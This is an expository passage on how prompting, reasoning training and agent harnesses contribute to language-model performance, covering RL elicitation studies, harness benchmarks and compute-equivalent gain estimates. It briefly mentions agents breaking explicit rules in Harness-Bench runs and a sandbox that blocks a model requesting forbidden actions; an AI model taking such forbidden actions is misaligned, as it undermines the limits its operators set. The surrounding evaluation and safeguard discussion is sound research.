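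Neither account requires a new architecture. Chollet's account places the search in software around a language model, which makes it part of the harness, while Sanfilippo's places the change in the weights. The rest of the disagreement is about whether "language model" means the network or the whole system, an ambiguity that also arose over the loop that feeds tokens back into a transformer.

### What the old prompt does now

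If a model already reasons without being told to, asking it to do so should make little difference. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested this in 2025. Telling models to think step by step generally helped those not specifically trained to reason, but only slightly on average. It also made their answers more variable and sometimes caused mistakes on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Many recent models wrote out steps anyway, so the request had little effect on them. Reasoning models gained very little accuracy, if any, and took much longer to answer.

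The worked examples in the original form of the prompt can even make results worse. DeepSeek found that examples in the prompt consistently lowered R1's performance, and it advised users to just describe the problem and the format they wanted.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, found a related reversal with a more elaborate prompt that told the model to reason step by step, use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and ignore common sense. In one GSM8K problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't show up, and she has invited 16 people. The correct number is 12 bags, at $2 each. With a plain step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o applied the reduction for absent guests twice and got 9. The stricter rules prevented this error.

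On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 88% with just the question, 93% with the plain step-by-step prompt and 97% with the rules. But on 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 96.36% with the plain prompt and 94.00% with the rules, a loss of 31 problems. Khan calls this the "Prompting Inversion" and attributes it to overly literal readings. GPT-4o's gain from the rules was only four problems, and Khan ran each problem once. The GPT-5 result compares the rules with the plain prompt, so it doesn't show that the plain prompt had stopped working.

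*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, July 2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason, on eight questions about how competing firms choose locations and prices. An AI judge scored 720 answers from 0 to 10. The table shows the average change in score compared with a prompt that had no extra instructions.

| Extra instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
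| Commit to a method before solving | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| State principles, then predict, then decide | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Argue against your own conclusion, then defend or revise it | −0.57 | −1.47 |

Singh thinks that committing to a method early interferes with reasoning the model already does. But stating principles first helped the same model, so steps supplied by a prompt don't always hurt a model that already reasons. The study tested only two models on eight questions, which is too few to show which kinds of instruction help in general. Singh calls the effects "architecture-dependent", but the study compares two kinds of training and gives no evidence that the architectures differ.

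### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

Many researchers think reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities that a model already has. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares it to a Formula 1 team that keeps the same chassis and engine all season but makes the car much faster by improving its aerodynamics. If this is right, training a model to reason has a lot in common with prompting it. Others think reinforcement learning teaches the model new skills.

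The best-known evidence for elicitation comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@$k$, where $k$ is the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

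Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva math problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the team read the reasoning for 25 of the hardest GSM8K questions the base model had solved, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. By contrast, fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

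In October 2026, Wang, Dravid and colleagues reproduced much of the effect of reinforcement learning with two tokens (*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*). They made the base model Olmo-3-7B start every answer with a period, two line breaks and the word "Okay". Its score on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Some other openings produced answers twice as long but scored below the unmodified model, so longer answers alone don't explain the gain. Reinforcement learning itself had made the model much more likely to start with the useful opening.

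This partly converts a weight change into text, though nobody has found a general way to do this. It reproduces the scores but not the exact outputs, and Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. They also studied only models that had gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

They also found why "Okay" worked. The word opened 83% of the AI-written reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's pre-training. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and retrained the model, starting answers with "Chicken" gave 37.2% on MATH-500, up from 2.4%. In another version, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then scored 17%, about the same as "Think step by step" at 15%. A prompt can therefore work because of what followed the same words in training, regardless of what the words mean.

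This complicates the case for elicitation. Olmo's base model could already reason partly because its developers had trained it on reasoning examples. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't add them deliberately. Reinforcement learning may therefore have drawn out abilities that the base models learned partly from other AI models' output.

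*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) also supports elicitation, with a more controlled experiment. Versions of a small model were taught to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or both, and were then trained on longer puzzles with reinforcement learning. Versions taught only one method leveled off at about 50% to 60%, while those taught both reached at least 95% by learning which method suited each puzzle. Reinforcement learning also made the methods already taught more reliable, but no version taught only one method discovered the other.

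The best evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability comes from longer training and from problems that combine skills. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer than usual and found problems that it could solve but the base model could not, however many attempts the base model had. NVIDIA researchers developed ProRL, and the company later introduced another method to get past the plateaus that such training reaches.

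Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that models can learn new skills by combining old ones. A model that can apply two functions separately may still be unable to apply one to the result of the other, and reinforcement learning can teach it to do so. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tested a similar idea on a transformer whose entire pre-training data was known. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved, even when the pre-trained model was given far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, as in STaR, helped at first, but the gains leveled off.

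In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two math skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero. A possible explanation, from *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), is that reinforcement learning can combine skills only if the model has first learned each one well enough.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed questions on which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what a model could solve and added a teacher's solutions to 20 of them before reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts, this raised the share of problems solved by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The training expanded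 what the models could do, but their new methods may have come from the teacher.

The two views differ partly in how they define ability. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts could be said to have the ability already, with reinforcement learning making it reliable, or to have no usable ability until training provides one. A more informative question is how much of the gain a simple prompt can recover.

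Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the base and trained versions of Qwen3-4B side by side on 120 AIME problems. The two versions' most likely next tokens differed at about 4% of positions.

| How the team generated the answers | Correct on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same start, with the base model's preferred token wherever the two disagree | 14.7% |
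| Base model, with the trained model's preferred token wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The opening word recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning, much less than the two-token opening did on the easier MATH-500 problems. Using the trained model's choices recovered 90.5%, even though the base model still wrote about 96% of the text. Zhang and colleagues also tried inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules, but this didn't reproduce the benefit of the later choices. On these harder problems, the base model needed the trained model for a few decisions that no simple prompt had supplied.

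## Software around the model and how much it contributes

A reasoning model can work out how to fix a bug, but it produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, opens the file, makes the change and runs the tests. The harness leaves the network's architecture unchanged, and often the weights too, but it adds memory, tools and repetition.

### One cycle of a coding agent

Suppose a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a function that averages a list of numbers but crashes when the list is empty. The table follows the loop described in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026).

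| Stage | What happens | Prompt, program or model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Codex combines its standing instructions, a list of tools, the permission rules, the current folder and the user's request | The program assembles the prompt |
| Reason | "With no numbers, the function divides by zero" | The model writes this |
| Act | The tests run | The model writes a request, and the program carries it out |
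| Observe | The error message goes onto the end of the earlier text | The program extends the prompt |
| Repeat | An edit and another test run follow | The model and the program take turns |
| Stop | A message tells the user that the function works | The model writes it without requesting a tool, so the program ends the loop |

The weights don't change between cycles, so whatever the first cycle revealed about the bug reaches the second through the prompt. The program therefore sends the whole history every time. If each cycle adds 1,000 tokens, the program sends 210,000 tokens over 20 cycles, although the final history is only 20,000 tokens long. Each prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, so the server can reuse most of its earlier computation. When the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

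*MedicalHarness* (2026) writes the cycle as procedures around a model $\pi$:

$$c_t = C(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The state $s_t$ includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. Procedure $C$ turns it into a prompt $c_t$, and the model responds with an action $a_t$, such as a request to run the tests. Procedure $U$ carries out the action and returns an observation $o_t$ and a new state. A third procedure, $T$, determines when to stop. Only the step that produces $a_t$ uses the neural network.

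### Why 95% per step becomes 36%

In spring 2023, programs such as AutoGPT gave language models this kind of loop and let them work alone, with poor results. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, explains the failures by compounding. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of completing 20 steps is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

With 99% reliability per step, it would be 82%.

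This calculation assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but a harness can let the model fix them. Suppose tests catch every error and the model gets one retry, again with a 95% chance of success. A step then fails only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises to 95%. If the tests catch only half of the errors, the chance is 59%.

Real agents repair many of their mistakes. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents recovered from about 90% of the tool errors in a sample of runs. Of 1,400 runs with full marks, 403 contained at least one error.

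### The same models in different harnesses

The first version of Harness-Bench, from May 2026, had 106 tasks, including code maintenance, data analysis and office work. Yao and colleagues ran every task with each combination of six harnesses and eight models, for a total of 5,088 runs. For each task, they kept the starting files, budget, time limit and grader the same across runs, but each harness used its own prompts, tools and retry rules.

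A run's score was the product of three numbers:

$$\text{score} = \text{security} \times \text{completion} \times \text{process}$$

The security score was 0 if the agent broke an explicit rule and 1 otherwise. An AI judge set the process score based on how well the agent used tools, handled failures and stayed consistent. A run that completed 80% of the work with a process score of 0.9 would get 0.72.

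Averaged over all eight models, the OpenClaw harness scored lowest, at 52.4 out of 100, and NanoBot scored highest, at 76.2. These averages don't show how much any one model gained, although McAteer presents the 23.8-point gap as one model's gain. The gap also doesn't measure the harness's share of an agent, so it doesn't support McAteer's conclusion that "Half the agent is the harness". Completion alone differed by almost as much, at 60.0% and 81.6%, so the gap doesn't come only from the AI judge.

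A later version of the benchmark has 300 tasks and reports a score for each pairing of its ten models and seven harnesses. The table shows the lowest and highest averages for five of the models on 274 general tasks.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 61.8 (Nanobot) | 70.3 (OpenCode) | 8.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 9.5 |
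| Gemma-4-31B | 52.2 (Nanobot) | 59.6 (Hermes) | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 39.2 |

Gaps of 5 to 10 points were typical, and Qwen3.8-27B was the exception. Part of its trouble with Goose was that it tried to call tools Goose doesn't have. This happened 69 times in the 261 runs that the team inspected, and the missing tool was almost always one for reading files. OpenCode has such a tool, while other models in Goose read files through the command line. These calls affected only 33 tasks, so they can't explain the whole gap. In other runs, the model made the right decisions but kept reconsidering them without writing a plan.

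Nanobot was the best harness in the first version but later the worst for six of the ten models. The tasks, scoring and models had all changed, so a harness's rank in one test is a poor guide to its rank in another. Each combination of harness and model also ran only once per task, which makes small gaps unreliable.

### Where the harness mattered little

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared commercial harnesses with METR's own. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. Its ReAct harness is a bare loop of acting and observing. Its Triframe harness generates several possible actions at each step and picks the one that other copies of the model rate highest.

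The comparison found no clear benefit from the commercial products. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. The products may have been at a disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively, whereas METR's agents worked alone.

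Opus 4.5 did benefit from Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. It scored 55.4% with Claude Code and 45.9% with a standard harness, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The same model and product can therefore show a large gain or none, depending on the tasks and the harness used for comparison.

A harness can also affect token use much more than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and most of these differences could be due to chance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. It took only slightly more turns, so most of the difference came from longer prompts on each turn. The difference in price is probably smaller, because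 the count includes text the server had already processed, for which providers charge less.

None of these experiments tested a model without a harness. Even the simplest harness had a loop and could run commands, and without those a model could not have edited a file. The comparisons therefore show how much one harness improves on another, which is much less than harnesses contribute in total. A better model can matter more than the choice of harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, the score on an earlier repair benchmark rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5.

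### Which parts help

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. They used ProgramBench, where an agent has to write from scratch a program that behaves like an existing one. The first row gives the starting scores, and the others show the change in percentage points.

| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.88 | 45.14 |
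| With tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| With subagents designed for this task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| With compaction of long histories | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| With all the parts tested | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| Claude Code instead | +9.45 | +7.62 |

A subagent is a separate run of the model that starts with a fresh history and handles one part of the job, such as comparing the new program's behavior with the original's. General-purpose subagents for design, coding and testing lowered the scores, so dividing the work didn't help by itself. Compaction cut prompt tokens by more than half for both models, but probably removed details that the agent needed later. A few parts produced most of the improvement that a commercial product provides.

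### From ReAct to absorption

Two early designs introduced different ways of giving a model tools. *ReAct* (2022) did it with a prompt. It enlarged the set of actions $A$ available to an agent by adding the set $\mathcal{L}$ of everything the agent could write:

$$\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L}$$

*ReAct* treated a written thought as one more kind of action. Worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to alternate thoughts with other actions, and the paper attributed its results to this alternation. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that success depended mainly on how closely the examples resembled the task.

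*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) used training instead. From a few demonstrations per tool, the model learned when to call a calculator, a search engine or a calendar, what to send it and how to use the result. The decision to call the calculator was now in the weights, but the calculator was still an ordinary program.

McAteer argues that the whole field is following this path. Developers train models inside a harness, the weights absorb what the harness used to supply, and engineers delete the parts no longer needed. For example, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to keep working across compactions, and Anthropic's team deleted 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its harness, according to *The best way to define a harness is as a "situated agent"* (2026).

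If models are taking over work the harness used to do, a more elaborate harness should help stronger models less. Hu and colleagues found this on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenCode's advantage over the simpler mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. Among DeepSeek's models, the advantage was largest for the mid-strength ones and almost disappeared for the strongest. On ProgramBench the pattern reversed, and only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode.

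*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested the same prediction on questions for general-purpose AI assistants, with five models and three harnesses. Its preregistered hypothesis was that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results contradicted it. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from structured harnesses, and its accuracy varied by up to 28 points.

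These results are consistent with McAteer's account, in which models move on to harder work as they absorb the old. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models specifically on repair tasks, which would explain why the extra software stopped helping there. But if new tasks keep creating uses for a harness, absorption doesn't imply that harnesses will contribute less overall.

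### What has stayed outside the weights

Codex handles permissions with a prompt that describes which folders the model may change and when it should ask the user, and a sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) that enforces the limits. Training could make the written rules unnecessary, but the sandbox is there in case the model requests something forbidden anyway. Macedo's definition of a harness requires this kind of control. McAteer accepts the exception, writing that "A model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions".

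File storage is a harder test, because McAteer lists memory among the functions that weights might absorb next. A model can learn when to take notes and what to write in them, but the notes differ for every user and change from minute to minute, while one set of fixed weights serves everyone. Each project could have its own weights, but the fixed patches that Mazzawi and colleagues computed made mistakes even with a 32-entry dictionary, and source code has to be exact. Other programs also have to be able to read it.

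Compaction has moved only partly out of the software around the model. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command, and Codex prompted the model for a summary. OpenAI's server now returns an encrypted item that stands in for the earlier conversation. Codex still counts the tokens, requests compaction at a set limit and replaces the old history with the result.

In each case, training can move a decision, such as what to save or which command to run, into the weights. Software outside the model still has to store the file, run the command and enforce the limit.

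### Prompt engineering and programmatic prompting

Harnesses assemble most of the prompts that agents use, and this has changed how people write and maintain them. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) argues that the change has produced two activities. In prompt engineering, a person writes an instruction, reads the answer and revises the wording. In programmatic prompting, a prompt is part of a software system, with a written specification, test cases, a version history and a way to undo changes.

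One of Dingler's examples is a prompt for summarizing customer support tickets, whose instructions could be identical in a chat window and in a program. In the chat window, the person who wrote the prompt reads one summary and decides whether it's good enough. In the programmatic version, the specification also requires a severity rating that follows a written standard on at least 97% of 114 reference tickets. When a new model lowers agreement from 97.4% to 91.2%, the test fails before customers see the result.

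Dingler argues that this is not a continuum, because the step from no specification to a poor one is a difference in kind. Testing on five examples estimates the same quantity as testing on 5,000, only less accurately. But without a written standard, there is no quantity to estimate, so nobody can say whether a new version is worse.

Dingler answers two objections. The first is that better models will make such care unnecessary. Dingler replies that better models encourage people to build more ambitious systems, which still need testing and protection from unexpected changes. The second is that the practice changes too fast to formalize yet. Dingler replies that specifications and tests have survived every change in software since the 1960s.

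A more serious difficulty is that the line separates ways of working, not systems. The same prompt sent to the same model produces the same computation, whether or not anyone has written a test for it. The line also has an exact starting point, but crossing it may make little difference. A team with one vague criterion and one test case is on the programmatic side, but it knows little more about its prompt than someone who has just read a few answers.

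Dingler also tried automating prompt writing. A model rewrote an instruction for rating support tickets, and a program kept the version that scored best. Correct ratings rose from six out of eight to seven. The winning instruction contained stray text from the model's deliberation, which the program hadn't checked for. One more correct rating is too small a gain to show that the method works, but the example shows that people can automate prompt writing and still have to define what counts as success.

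### Architecture at the level of the whole system

If "architecture" means the fixed plan of a neural network, a harness can't be one. But the procedures $C$, $U$ and $T$ are also a plan of operations, with the network as one component, so the word could apply to that larger plan. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view, treating a harness as the system a model runs in rather than as a wrapper for prompts.

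The larger plan has at least two properties that no prompt can supply. One is storage beyond the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. A fixed-length window has a finite number of possible contents, so a model that always picks the most probable token and can use nothing outside the window must eventually stop or repeat itself. The theorems on chain of thought avoid this limit by assuming the model can look back at everything it has written. Files remove the limit in practice, as long as the model can find what it needs in them.

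The other property is interaction with the outside world. A model cannot work out the contents of a file it has never been given by reasoning alone, and an edit it describes has no effect until something carries it out.

By the earlier test, a system with storage and tools differs in kind from a model that only receives prompts. Creating that difference takes very little software. A person could copy a model's commands into a terminal and paste the results back, and the system would have both properties. Planning lists, subagents and better editing tools then improve the system by degrees, and most comparisons of harnesses measure those improvements.

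The strongest reason not to call a harness an "architecture" is that harnesses are easy to replace. A network's weights work only with the architecture they were trained for, while Opus 4.5 works unchanged in Claude Code or METR's simple loop. Harnesses aren't fully interchangeable, though. Zhang and colleagues ran more than 52,000 attempts and found that the ranking of harnesses depended on the model and the benchmark. Training a model together with its harness could make its performance depend more on that harness.

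When the whole system is treated as the unit, its score can rise even though the network stays the same. According to McAteer, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive games, when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and added compaction.

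## Measuring prompts, tools and harnesses in units of training compute

OpenAI's changes to the software around GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 by 25 percentage points. In 2022, worked examples with written reasoning raised PaLM 62B's score on GSM8K by 20 points. It's hard to say which was the bigger advance, because a point on one test doesn't represent the same improvement as a point on another. In the 2023 Epoch AI survey that sorted such techniques into five categories, Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Pablo Villalobos and Guillem Bas proposed measuring the gain from each technique in a common unit, the extra training compute a developer would have needed to get the same gain without it.

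"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" defines a technique's compute-equivalent gain as how much training compute would have to increase to improve performance as much as the technique does. This measure puts a prompt, a calculator and a larger training run on one scale, but two techniques with the same gain can still differ in kind.

### How to calculate the gain

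Let $C$ be the compute that a developer spends on training. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute $C$ and record its score.
2. Record the score of an equally expensive model that uses the technique.
3. Estimate $C'$, the compute that would bring a model to that higher score without the technique.
4. Divide the second amount by the first:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

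In the 2022 chain-of-thought experiment, PaLM 62B scored 9.6% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 29.9% with chain of thought. PaLM 540B scored 17.9% with ordinary examples. Google trained both models on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their number of weights, and the larger model used about 9 times as much. The gain from chain of thought was therefore equivalent to more than a ninefold increase in training compute.

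It may have been much more. If every further ninefold increase in compute added the same 8.3 points, matching the prompt would have taken about 200 times the compute. But no larger PaLM existed to check this, and two scores are a poor basis for a trend. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other teams' papers instead of running experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds like this one.

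### Estimates for six techniques

The table gives six of their estimates, for models from 2020 to 2023. LATS is an agent that explores several sequences of actions and returns to the most promising. In verification, a second copy of the model, fine-tuned to recognize correct solutions, picks the best of 100 attempts. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
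|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples) | More than 26 on a set of language tasks, about 2 on two other tests | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times as much |
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, math and dates, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| LATS | More than 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times as much |
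| Verification | More than 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | About 200 times as much |
| InstructGPT | More than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

According to Epoch AI's summary of the survey, the typical gain on relevant tests was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 5 to 30. The one-time cost was usually below 1% of the cost of the original training run, and for prompts it was zero.

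Some techniques instead use more compute for each answer. LATS considers five options at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice per option, for a total of up to 80 calls. That is a trivial expense for someone who wants one answer, but it could be the largest expense for a company that answers millions of questions. The gain of 10 comes from comparing GPT-3.5 using LATS with GPT-4 prompted with ordinary examples. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so even this bound depends on outside estimates.

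### What InstructGPT's 3,900 leaves out

OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 13,000 human demonstrations of following instructions, then using reinforcement learning to train it to produce answers that people preferred. When human judges compared the models' answers, the fine-tuning helped more than making the model 30 times larger, and the reinforcement learning helped more than making it 130 times larger. Davidson and colleagues multiplied 30 by 130 to get 3,900, but in a footnote in the same paper they multiplied 4 by 130 and got 520.

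The judges also measured exactly what the second stage had trained the model to do. On many standard language tests, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3. On the three tests where it improved most, one about truthfulness and two about summarizing, a version with 1.3 billion weights beat GPT-3 with 175 billion, a gain equivalent to increasing the number of weights more than 130-fold. A single average over all these tests would not describe the result on any of them. InstructGPT's training made GPT-3 much easier to use but left many of its other abilities about the same.

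Newer techniques can be just as uneven. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) tested a technique that adds almost no overhead, using models that don't reason at length before answering. The technique raised scores in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, typically by 0.1 to 3.2 points, but it raised Qwen-3.5-9B's score on GPQA by 15 points.

A high number can also mean that extra training hardly helps. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds one point to a test score, a prompt that adds three points has a gain of 1,000, even though three points may not matter. Researchers also tend to publish results on tests where their technique does well, which pushes the estimates up.

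No amount of extra training can match what some techniques add. A model without tools can't read a file on someone's computer, however long its developer trains it, so there is no $C'$ to put in the formula. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many agents and suggested comparing agents with each other, which Harness-Bench later did for harnesses. Training compute can therefore measure differences of degree, but not the effect of a technique that meets the earlier test for a difference in kind.

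### Gains that change with size or combine badly

PaLM also shows that an improvement can be scale-dependent, meaning that its benefit changes as the model's size and training compute grow. Chain of thought made the 8-billion-weight model slightly worse at GSM8K, so its gain there was below 1. At 62 billion weights the gain was more than 9. At 540 billion the score rose by 39 points, but this method can't measure the gain because there is no larger PaLM to compare it with.

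This dependence makes the definition ambiguous. One could also define the gain as how much less compute an enhanced model needs to match a plain one. With chain of thought, a model matches plain PaLM 540B's score at somewhere between 8 and 62 billion weights, a 9- to 67-fold reduction. The two definitions would agree for a technique that helped equally at every size.

PaLM 540B was also trained on too little text for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it was, which inflated the estimate of the prompt's gain. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they found smaller gains for chain of thought.

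It is also unclear how gains combine. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Minerva could then answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. The table gives estimated gains with and without this voting.

| Test | Further training alone | With voting as well | Effect of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 1.2 times |
| MMLU, science and math questions | 5 | 12 | 2.4 times |
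| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 2,400 | 36 times |
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | About 700 times |

Davidson and colleagues thought some of these numbers were implausibly high, probably because they had assumed that scores rise by the same amount each time compute doubles. They also suspected that combining techniques for the same task brings diminishing returns. Otherwise, chain of thought, Toolformer and verification would together be worth more than 4,000 times the training compute. Few studies had tested techniques both separately and together, so the team couldn't measure how much the gains overlap.

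### Two attempts to forecast the gains

SaferAI, a group that assesses the risks of advanced models, tried to estimate how quickly these gains grow over time. It was concerned about models whose weights have been made public or stolen. The weights stay the same, but people keep inventing better ways to use them, so the risk depends on techniques that don't exist yet. SaferAI produced very rough rates of improvement and concluded that the data were insufficient. It called for experiments on how techniques combine, and for direct tests of dangerous abilities instead of estimates of the gain on a hypothetical average task.

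Later evidence supports that caution. The largest gain since then came from training models to reason, and extrapolating from the techniques known in 2023 would have given little indication of how large that gain would be.

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made a much bolder forecast in the essay series *Situational Awareness*, calling artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He divided progress into three parts. The first two were training compute, which was growing by about half an order of magnitude (3.2 times) a year, and algorithmic efficiency (getting the same result from less compute), which was growing at about the same rate. Over four years, each would grow 100-fold, for a combined gain of 10,000-fold. The third part was "unhobbling", his word for removing obstacles that keep a model from using its abilities, as when a chatbot becomes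 an agent.

The forecast draws the proposed boundary between prompting and architecture by counting new architectures mostly as algorithmic efficiency, and prompts, tools and harnesses as unhobbling.

By June 2025, public figures were broadly consistent with the growth in compute and efficiency, although recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic used only a third to a half of the training compute that the trend implied. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Gains from unhobbling made up for the lower compute here, which suggests that the categories can substitute for each other.

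Converting unhobbling into compute has been much harder. One rough conversion, based on public results from the year to May 2025, gives 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, with a range from 0.2 to 0.9. Over four years, the low end would multiply effective compute by about 6 and the high end by about 4,000. A forecast that adds this category to the others includes that uncertainty.

Overall progress did speed up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on its index of many benchmarks rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which would count as unhobbling. But the estimated turning point is about five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so unless that estimate is wrong, reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

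The word "unhobbling" also implies that later training draws out abilities a model already has rather than adding new ones, which is debated. *Beyond Compression* (2026) found that which of these happens depends on the difficulty of the problems. Given enough attempts, models solved nearly all of the easier competition problems both before and after such training, so training mainly let them reach correct answers in fewer attempts. On harder AIME problems, trained models solved some that the base model didn't, so "unhobbling" doesn't accurately describe that result.

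### How large the gain from reasoning was

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. Matching o1 on GPQA Diamond would take about nine times the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

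Ho and Berg repeated the exercise with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the cost of training. They thought the gain was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these tests.

The estimate rests on guesses about which model came from which. It also doesn't account for other improvements in training over the same period, which could have made the gain from reasoning look smaller than it was. The gain again varied with the test. One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on practice AIME problems as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models were essentially no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked, and reasoning helped little with guessing where a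 photograph was taken. Reasoning is still more general than many of the techniques in the 2023 survey.

### Better training or longer answers

Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer answers, because users can switch off its long reasoning. They attributed the improvement that remained with reasoning off to training, and the rest to longer answers. The two contributions were about equal. Because the gains multiply, if the total gain were tenfold, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2.

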